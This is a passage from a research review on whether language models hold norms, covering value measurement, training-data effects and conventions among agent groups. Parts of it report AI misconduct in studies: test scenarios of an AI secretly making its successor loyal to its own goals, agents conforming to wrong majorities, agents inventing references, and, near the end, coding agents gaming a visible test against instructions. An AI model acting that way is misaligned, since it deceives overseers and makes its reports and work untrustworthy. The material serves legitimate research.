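Ten models took both tests, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have newer successors. Forty-seven people in the United States also took both, answering a sample of the scenes. The correlation between declared values and those expressed in choices averaged only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for the people.

If the gap shows that models have no values of their own, it shows the same about people. Each correlation is also imprecise because it compares only ten values. And the scenes may measure something besides values. The ten models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or above, and their average correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, although individual people differed widely. Huang and colleagues think that models have converged on the same values, but the agreement could also arise because some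 of the options were simply better advice. Someone who values authority highly might still see that proposing a meeting will work better than issuing demands.

Across five wordings of the instructions, the models' scores varied by 2.5% on the scenes, compared with 9.3% on the questionnaire. Changing the task itself had a small but consistent effect. Four models picked the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time, but they did worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. Gemini's accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

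Models are also unreliable when they explain particular choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two imaginary drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that had mattered most. Each drug, for instance, had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and neither drug in a pair was better on everything. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

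To infer what had actually mattered, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, each *d* is A's lead over B on one attribute, counted in levels, and each β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose a model's weight is 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and equal on the rest. The sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives A a probability of about 38%. The formula therefore predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

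On 100 new problems, the formulas predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred because two attributes mattered almost equally, since disagreement was much rarer where one attribute clearly dominated. But the formulas often explained the choices better than the models did. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute and asked again. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. These are product comparisons and not moral choices, but they show that a model can choose systematically while poorly describing how it does so.

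Chetvergov and colleagues respond to such gaps by treating the interface and the scorer as part of what researchers measure. They took 5,144 situations from four collections, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. For each situation, a model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer. It then chose between its own answer and the ready-made ones.

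In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but it chose a different response in every paired comparison that included it. When it answered freely, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control, so an average of the three results would not describe any of them. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the rankings of ten values from ratings and from paired choices correlated at 0.73, but those from ratings and from free answers correlated at only 0.43.

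Under the proposal, a report would state each result with its interface, scorer and coverage, and would combine results only where tests showed that they agreed. One claim that passed, that a model's ratings predict its paired choices, met every requirement in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. In all 17 eligible configurations, models also preferred their own earlier answers to the ready-made ones. No configuration had enough usable data to support the claim that ratings and free answers express the same values. The proposal is sensible, though it leaves open whether the separate results have a common cause in the model.

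### Whether a rule for changing answers belongs to the model

Someone who believes that norms are embedded in models can accept nearly all of this evidence. A person with a stable character still jokes with friends and is solemn at funerals, because the norms differ between the two settings. Similarly, a model may contain a stable rule that determines how its answers depend on the setting. That rule would then be a property of the model, even though the answers change.

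In one sense, a frozen model must have a rule that links settings to answers, because its weights and the complete input together determine the probability of every possible answer. But that would be just as true of a model whose answers followed no discoverable pattern, so it can't support a claim about norms. The rule is interesting only if researchers can learn it from some settings and use it to predict behaviour in others.

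Trhlik and colleagues report figures that allow a rough test. For Llama-3.3-70B, they subtracted the Northern countries' average rank on questions of taste from the Southern countries' average. The result would be 7.5 if every Northern country ranked above every Southern one, and zero if the two groups had the same average rank.

| Setting | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
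| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An auditor who tested every setting except the school essay and averaged the results would have predicted 2.04 for the essay, close to the measured figure of 2.21. Leaving out the vlog instead would have led to a prediction of 2.43, far above the measured 0.67. The Reddit result would have been little help in predicting the vlog figure, although both formats are informal. The low vlog figure largely survived the rewording, so this model does have a fairly stable response to vlogs, even though the average of the other four settings does not predict it.

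The other studies offer only partial tests. Freedman and Toni predicted new choices well, but they fitted a separate formula for each subject, so their result applies to new cases in a familiar setting. Chetvergov and colleagues found that ratings predicted paired choices better than chance in each of their four collections, for all 17 configurations with usable data. This pattern held across subjects, but always in the same test format.

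They also trained probes to identify a model's answers from its internal activity in one collection, then applied them to the others. The probes worked for ratings and, less well, for free answers, but did worse on paired choices than a baseline with shuffled labels. The test was generous because the activity was recorded after the model had answered.

A proper test would measure many models in many settings, then hold back one setting, such as a legal memo or a medical note, for one of the models. Researchers would write down their predictions before running it. The simplest prediction is the model's own average, and a slightly better one also allows for the new setting:

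prediction = this model's average + (other models' average in the new setting − other models' average in the old settings)

If the model's own average closely predicted its responses in a new setting, that would favour fixed norms in the model. If the average failed but a rule learned from the model's responses to earlier changes of format and audience succeeded, the norms would still belong to the model, as a disposition to respond to settings in a certain way. If the prediction became accurate only after adding the correction from other models, the setting would explain much of the measured norm. If every prediction failed, so that researchers had to run the model in each new setting to find out what it would do, a measured norm would belong to the model and the setting together. That result would fit situated accounts and doubts that the causes can be separated.

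The correction from other models might well have helped with the vlog, because all five models moved towards the Global South there. They may have done so because the vlog format has expectations that any competent writer would meet, or because they learned the same habit from similar training text. Researchers would have to change the training to distinguish these explanations, because changing the setting can't do so.

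## Whether a norm can be traced to its source in training

Anyone who controls a model's training can test where one of its norms came from. For example, if a model favours the Global North less in a vlog script than in a news article, its developer could retrain the model without vlog transcripts and see whether the difference disappears. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers mostly compare saved copies of one model, or train small models on data they designed. Others try to link an answer to particular documents, and sociologists study the people who chose and labelled the data.

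### When a stance appears

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same question to find out when the answer changed. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this during the post-training of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five written answers to each. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 92% of a sample of 100.

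One study measured how much the probability of each stance changed during a stage of training, and how far into the stage it came close to its peak or low point. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly raised that probability but increased the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

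To see why, Bhatia and colleagues picked out the training examples that most resembled their test questions. About 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the dataset's answers.

The researchers then continued training with two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They concluded that this stage barely changes a model's values, but their results vary more than this suggests. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback. But SimPO, a method similar to DPO that uses no frozen copy of the model, raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

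Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in tone or length and express nearly the same values. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by only 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, didn't raise it at all, though weakening the penalty allowed more movement. The effect of a wide gap in values therefore depends on the training method.

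Checkpoints show when a stance appeared, but its cause may lie earlier in training. Fine-tuning on WildChat might teach a model to be neutral, or it might bring out a way of answering that the model had already learned in pretraining. This study did not examine pretraining.

### Training on a known mixture of opinions

In *Value Drifts*, the researchers had to estimate which opinions their fine-tuning data contained. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their own training sets, so they knew exactly what each model had been taught. They took questions from American opinion surveys, keeping those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They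 trained the models on half of the questions, in 25 rewordings each, and kept the other half out of training to see whether a preference would spread to new questions.

Each pair had 11 training sets with the same questions, in which the first group's share of the answers, *p*, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) each went through five training paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Any stage before the last used an even mixture of the two groups' answers.

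The mixture works differently in each method. In fine-tuning, it determines which group's answer the model learns to copy. In DPO, every example contains both groups' answers, and the mixture determines how often the first group's answer is preferred. In GRPO, a random draw determines which group's answer is rewarded each time a question comes up.

Liu and colleagues measured the result with an agreement score:

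Agr(*p*) = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of test questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and *n*₂ is the same for the second group. Answers that match neither group are left out. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond its training data:

Amp(*p*) = Agr(*p*) − *p*, if *p* is above 0.5

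Amp(*p*) = *p* − Agr(*p*), if *p* is below 0.5

For example, Llama was fine-tuned on a set of answers, 60% from Democrats and 40% from Republicans. It then agreed with Democrats on about 72 of the 100 questions it had seen in reworded form, and with Republicans on about 28. Its agreement score was 0.72, and its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

Part of this effect comes from counting only the model's most probable answer. If a model has learned perfectly that 60% of the answers to a question are Democratic, and it always gives its most probable answer, it will give the Democratic one every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification persisted, but it was lower on all five paths, and the drop was largest for fine-tuning alone. The ranking of the paths can also change depending on which score is used. The simpler score is still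 the relevant one for a product that always gives its most probable answer.

The table below gives the amplification for each path in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether further training could remove a political preference. Liu and colleagues took 33 models they had already fine-tuned on different mixtures and put them through the rest of each path, trying all 11 mixtures in the final stage. For the path in the first row, this meant a second round of fine-tuning.

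| Training path | Average amplification | Models that no final mixture brought back to balance, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 | at most 6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 | at most 6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 17 |

The path that amplified least was also the hardest to reverse. A second round of fine-tuning on a nearly even mixture removed every preference, but DPO preserved more of what the model had learned before. A Llama model that had learned only Republican answers still sided with Republicans after DPO with 60% Democratic answers, was balanced at 70%, and sided with Democrats at 80% and above. The same model still sided with Republicans after GRPO, even when only Democratic answers earned a reward.

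This is probably because GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's attempts at the same question. If the model never gives the Democratic answer, every attempt gets zero reward, so it has no differences to learn from. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak amplification when GRPO follows DPO. They say DPO leaves a model so confident that most of its attempts at a question are the same.

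On questions left out of training, the models usually shifted in the same direction as the mixture but by less, so there was little amplification. Amplification also largely disappeared when models were trained to write out their reasoning before answering and were tested that way.

A developer can measure the effects of the mixture and the path by varying each separately, as Liu and colleagues did. But neither accounts for a fixed share of the result, just as Lewontin argued about genes and environment.

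Working backwards from a finished model to its training data is much harder. Llama reached an agreement score of 0.75 after DPO with 60% Democratic answers, and 0.74 after DPO and GRPO with 80%. An auditor who saw only these scores couldn't tell which mixture had produced which model.

A developer who has kept the checkpoints can find out more. Liu and colleagues undid half of the change that the last stage had made to a model's weights and asked the questions again. Among two-stage models that had ended up siding with Democrats, those that had started out Republican switched 59% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, while those that had been Democratic from the start switched 1%. Such a test can show in which stage a preference arose, even when two finished models give similar answers.

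The results concern survey opinions, not norms, and come from fairly small models. The two groups' answers were also often similar overall, even where their most common answers differed.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

Companies often train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether distillation can pass a preference from a teacher model to a student, even when the answers have nothing to do with opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections: common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. Then they trained three smaller students on the answers and gave the students the opinion survey.

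Students of the two kinds of teacher differed in the expected direction, but only slightly. On questions covered by the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points, while the students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. OLMo students showed the largest gap, so the effect isn't confined to models from the teacher's own family.

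Some of the transfer could come from a habit of picking certain option numbers. The teachers picked option 1 for 13% to 95% of the common-sense puzzles, depending on their opinion training, although it was correct for 51%. A student could carry that habit into a survey that also has numbered options. But preferences also transferred through the exam questions, which had lettered options, and through mathematics answers written out in full.

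Searching such a student's new training data would turn up no political opinions. The developer would need to know which model wrote the answers and how that model was trained.

### Changing what a model reads first

Pretraining is the most expensive stage to vary. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) began this line of work by tracing political bias from training text into later uses of a model. In more recent experiments, researchers train models from scratch on altered text.

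Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model learns how an AI should behave from what people write about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. For the other two, they added millions of machine-written documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in risky situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

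Each test question offered an acceptable and an unacceptable action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Some questions described situations that also appeared in the added documents. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

| Pretraining text | Unacceptable choices, situations matched by documents | Unacceptable choices, textbook questions |
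|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would make the unacceptable choice half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% seem to reflect little preference either way more than learned misbehavior. The bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions.

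All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the unacceptable choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's earlier training data contained plenty of it. An auditor who tested only the finished models could easily have mistaken the model trained on ordinary text for the one trained on bad examples.

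Later training may override earlier training mainly where the two cover the same topics. That would explain the apparent conflict between this result and the conclusion in *Value Drifts* that fine-tuning sets a model's values. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, while their tests concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a mixture of opinions had much more effect on the questions it covered than on others.

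The timing of the text also matters. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of timing by inserting the same documents depicting a well-behaved assistant at the start of pretraining, in a later phase or in both, and then giving every model identical post-training.

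A model can also be affected indirectly by the pretraining of the scorer that rates its answers in reinforcement learning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared scorers built on Llama with scorers built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The two groups of scorers had different values even when trained on the same preference data, and the researchers traced the differences to the pretrained models. A norm that first appears during reinforcement learning may therefore come from the text used to pretrain the scorer.

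Models also seem to acquire the basis for moral judgement early in training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for directions in models' internal activity that correspond to five kinds of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty. Base models already had directions for all five, and post-training changed them differently across model families. A base model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favouring either, so fine-tuning could still determine which side a model takes.

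### From an answer back to documents

These experiments trace behaviour to a stage of training or a large group of documents, while data attribution aims to find the individual documents behind an answer. A document's influence is the difference between the answer's probability under the actual model and its probability under a model trained without that document. Measuring this directly would require a new training run for every document. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor, so testing a thousand documents would take about 20 million hours.

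Researchers therefore estimate influence from a single trained model. If *o* is the answer, *z* the document and *n* the number of training documents, a standard estimate is

influence of *z* on log *p*(*o*) ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇log *p*(*o*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*z*)

The term ∇log *p*(*z*) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the document more probable, and ∇log *p*(*o*) is the corresponding direction for the answer. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, so the estimate can allow for some weights being easier to move than others. The document made the answer more likely if the two directions agree after this adjustment, and less likely if they oppose each other.

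The calculation is still enormous. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, *H* has almost 48 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it roughly. They also need a direction for every document, which takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus again. They can save effort by first searching for documents that resemble the answer, but this would miss the mathematics answers that passed on political preferences in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error and that nothing has changed the weights since, but a chatbot goes through several more stages of training.

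Norms are also hard to trace because many documents repeat them. If a million documents show people thanking a waiter, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero, even though the model might never have learned the custom if all of them were missing. Adding up the million estimates isn't reliable either, because the formula describes small changes to the training data, not the loss of a whole category. Attribution is therefore better suited to finding the source of a rare phrase or an odd fact. For a widespread norm, it makes more sense to remove a whole category of text and retrain, as Tice and colleagues did.

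Bhatia and colleagues compared test questions with similar training examples, an alternative that needs little computation. The comparison can show that the data lean the same way as the model, but not how the model would have answered without those examples.

### The people who choose and label

A training experiment starts from a dataset that already exists or that the researchers have designed. In *Pixels and Weights*, the sociologist Engdahl (2025) studied how people make a dataset. Engdahl spent 14 months following a project to collect first-person videos of daily life, using interviews, recorded workshops, online forums and the project's documents. Almost a thousand people in several countries wore cameras while they cooked, cleaned, shopped or played games. Computer scientists wanted the videos for systems such as smart glasses that recognise what the wearer is doing.

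To decide what counts as daily life, the team took its categories from an American government survey of how people spend their time. Those categories involve judgments about how to classify what people do. For example, the survey counts making breakfast as a household activity, not childcare, even when the breakfast is for a child.

The list didn't always fit the lives of participants in other countries, so one senior staff member asked people about their routines and hobbies and let them film unlisted activities, such as rock climbing. Staff also limited how long people could film one activity, because many hours of cycling would add little to training. They told participants to keep tattoos and other identifying marks out of view where they could.

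Workers at two companies in the Global South then followed detailed guidelines to describe the videos in about four million short sentences. A typical sentence describes the camera wearer folding a pizza box. The guidelines left out what the wearer felt or intended. Two people described each five-minute clip so that the team could correct mistakes and get fuller descriptions.

The team presented the result as "unscripted" and captured "in the wild". Engdahl argues that this description hides the work of arranging what people filmed and how. Someone with only the finished videos could measure how much cycling they contained, but wouldn't know that staff had limited it, or why. They also couldn't tell whether tattoos were rare among the participants or just kept out of the videos.

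Engdahl's account doesn't show what a model learns from these choices. A system trained on the videos might fail to recognise activities missing from the American list, or the list might make no noticeable difference because participants could add their own activities.

### Studying a platform from outside

Few companies would let a sociologist watch them build a recommender system. For such cases, *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2023) proposes "encircling", a method adapted from research on secretive security organisations. Researchers study the system in three layers, starting with the knowledge and habits that engineers bring from their field, then the conditions in a particular company, such as its business model and the laws it has to follow, and finally the values visible in the product itself.

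Rieder and colleagues apply this to YouTube. They trace the first layer to GroupLens, a collaborative filtering system from 1994. They think this tradition partly explains why recommenders have trouble with misinformation, since a system that uses only data on behaviour cannot judge content.

For the second layer, they compare three papers that YouTube's engineers published in 2010, 2016 and 2019, each with a different standard for a good recommendation. In 2010 the engineers wanted recommendations to be diverse and users to understand why they saw a video. Neither aim appears in the later papers. By 2016 the engineers preferred watch time to clicks as a measure of success, because counting clicks rewarded videos with misleading titles. In 2019 the engineers distinguished engagement, such as clicking on a video, from satisfaction, such as liking it.

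For the third layer, they look at what users can do. YouTube's users could mark a video "not interested", but they had few other ways to influence their recommendations and couldn't make their subscriptions the default page. Researchers can also collect recommendations automatically and look for patterns, but those patterns depend on what billions of people watch and upload as well as on the company's choices.

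Encircling can uncover goals that a company has abandoned, which no test of the current system would reveal. But papers by a company's engineers also serve as public justification, and a goal that disappears from them may still guide the system. Rieder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify which factors cause YouTube's recommendations.

Training experiments can measure the effect of a choice only after somebody has noticed that it was a choice, and fieldwork is a good way to notice such choices. To follow up on Engdahl's observations, researchers could train one model on videos selected with the American list and another on videos whose makers decided for themselves what belonged to their day, then test both in homes in several countries. Only YouTube itself could run a comparable test on its platform, for example by giving similar groups of viewers recommenders that differ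 only in whether they count clicks or watch time.

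## Whether interaction among systems produces norms that no single model has

Once someone has found a norm in a particular system, retraining and fieldwork can show where it came from. But when several copies of a model work together, the group may settle into a habit that no copy shows alone, and an auditor who tests only one copy will miss it. Auditors would also find it hard to tell whether such a habit is a norm, because agents can come to behave alike for many other reasons.

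### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that assume nothing about how an agent thinks, so researchers can apply them to people, animals and programs:

1. Does behaviour within the group become more alike? If not, there is no regularity to explain.
2. Does the regularity disappear when members can no longer affect each other's stakes? A stake is anything that an agent acts as if it cared about, such as points, income or standing in a group. If the regularity disappears, the members were maintaining it.
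3. Does the group settle on different behaviour when researchers start it again under similar conditions? If so, the regularity has the arbitrariness of a norm.

A regularity that persists after sanctions stop can still count as a norm if the same community enforced it in the past. This allows for internalised norms such as tipping.

Financial markets show why the third test is needed. High-frequency trading firms compete to react to price changes a few thousandths of a second before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Slow firms lose profits to fast ones, and no firm would pay for speed if it had no competitors, so the firms' effects on each other sustain the race. But every market with continuous trading ends up in the same race towards the fastest speed technology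 allows. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, because the firms maintain the regularity but the structure of their interaction permits only one outcome.

Anagnou and Salge cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. The algorithms arrived at different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Many different prices could last because the algorithms could punish a low price, whereas traders can't punish a competitor for being fast.

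### A convention among 24 agents

The best-known experiment on conventions among language models uses the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with human volunteers. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt didn't mention a wider group, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

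Each group nevertheless came to use a single name. Three of the four models tested reached agreement by the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the convention is a norm because behaviour converges, partners can raise or lower each other's scores, and different runs end on different names.

The third condition holds only weakly, because some names won much more often than others. This was true even of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which showed no significant preference among the ten letters without memory of earlier play. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every step, so its order can't explain the result.

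To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list of names to two letters, Q and M, and tracked Llama 3.1's first choices. It initially picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. After one interaction, it almost always kept a name that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, so the two letters remained about equally common.

The bias appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. M then appeared in more of the successful pairs, which led more agents to choose it. Testing the model with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias, because it exists only in the model's responses to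 certain histories.

To test how firmly the groups held to a letter they had agreed on, the researchers added agents who always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even without the added agents.

Nobody has run Anagnou and Salge's second test, which makes the points independent of the partner's choice, on this game. Saab and Abdallah (2026) made a related change in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Their groups of ten agents chose among made-up words, and in some runs the prompt left out the record of the agent's and its partners' past choices. All 90 runs with the record reached full agreement at least briefly, while none of the 45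 runs without it ended in agreement. Agents without the record still saw their own rewards, so rewards alone didn't produce a convention.

### Larger groups, fewer outcomes

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), varied the size of the group. Running thousands of language models at once would cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. This was practical because, with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. In checks, the simulations closely matched groups of real models.

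One study tested four models on 11 pairs of words with social connotations, such as "her" and "his". Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Llama agents on their own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings.

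As groups grew, they settled on one particular word in more of the runs. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose that word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Small groups can settle on either M or Q, while in large groups luck averages out and the models' slight lean toward M decides the outcome. As a rough calculation, if each agent independently picks M with a probability of 56% and Q otherwise, Q will lead by chance about one time in five in a group of 24, and the group may then build on that lead. In a group of 1,000, Q will lead less than once in 10,000 tries.

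If every run ends on the same word, the convention fails the third test, and Anagnou and Salge reclassify it from a norm to social scaffolding. According to the mathematical analysis in a 2025 preprint of the group-size study, a large group would sometimes also keep using the losing word if its members all agreed on it at the start. This doesn't change Anagnou and Salge's classification, because they count only outcomes that groups reach from similar starting conditions.

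The verdict is awkward because an agent that uses the wrong word loses 50 points whether its group has 24 members or 10,000. The third test could also exclude human rules that nearly every society has reached, such as the rule against killing one's neighbours. Westra and colleagues' definition requires only that members' reactions maintain the pattern, so it would still cover the large group's convention. The third test is better understood as a measure of how much a group's history matters than as a test of what counts as a norm.

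The group-size study also bears on whether such a norm belongs to the group or to the model. In *Groups of AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, an announcement by City St George's, University of London, Flint Ashery says that what the agents do together can't be reduced to what they do alone. The group's choice indeed can't be inferred from an agent's first answer, which may show no preference. But the simulations used only probabilities that the researchers had extracted from single models. Those probabilities, the rules of the game and the size of the group are enough to predict which word a large group will choose, and the odds of each word in a small one. Someone who thinks norms sit in the model could fairly say that the tendencies that produce the norm were already in the single models, though an auditor would have to simulate the group to find out which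 norm they produce.

### Conformity without a community

Agents can also enter a group with social habits that no one in it has rewarded or punished. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose volunteers often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. The prompt listed the answers of several imaginary participants and then told the model it was its turn. For factual questions, the researchers used only ones the model had answered correctly on its own.

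All the models sometimes switched to the majority's wrong answer, and they did so more often as the majority grew. When the imaginary participants gave a random mix of wrong answers, a Llama model's accuracy hardly fell, so the participants' unanimity, rather than the presence of other answers, had misled it. Adding one participant with a different wrong answer also reduced conformity. Models conformed more when they were less confident, and the Llama model conformed more in subjects it knew less well.

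Anagnou and Salge don't count this conformity as a norm, because the other participants are lines of text that can't respond to the model or be affected by it. Asch's volunteers sat in a room with people who might think less of them, whereas the model has only an emulated stake in agreement, inherited from its training. Instruction-tuned models conformed less than the base models they came from, which suggests that the tendency to conform originates in pretraining.

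But a model may copy the majority to get the answer right rather than to be accepted. To separate these motives, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. They placed the model in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and stated that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other.

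Four of the six models conformed more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance evaluation. It also conformed more when told it would keep working with the same people. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, reacted to none of these changes. Making the ballot public adds no information about fruit, so these results suggest that the stake the models emulate is at least partly acceptance by the group. But a model might instead treat any mention of an evaluation as a hint about the answer its user wants.

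Anagnou and Salge call such conformity an emulated regularity. People maintained it in the communities whose writing the model learned from, but the agents that display it have never maintained it among themselves. It could become a norm in a group whose members can reward agreement or punish dissent. Anagnou and Salge accept that raters perform a kind of social maintenance when they reward a model's answers during post-training, but those rewards stop once the model is in use.

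Conformity can affect groups even without sanctions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests on groups of 20 to 500 agents, which measured how strongly the majority attracted each agent and how strongly the agent favoured one opinion regardless of the majority. In larger groups, the majority's pull stayed the same or grew, while the agents' own preferences tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be at least as likely as smaller ones to adopt an opinion that their members would not have favoured alone.

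### A social network and two kinds of team

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic forums. It had about 2.6 million registered agents when Li, Li and Zhou studied it for *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared posts from different days. The average post soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained as different from one another as before. By this measure, the agents' behaviour did not become more alike, so the network fails the first of Anagnou and Salge's tests.

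The agents also largely ignored feedback on their posts and didn't become more like the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents often made up their references to influential members. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact aren't enough to socialise agents. Their evidence is strong for the content of posts, but it could miss shared habits elsewhere, such as in how agents greet each other or what they vote for.

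In programming teams, by contrast, bad behaviour spread quickly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code just to pass the test. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

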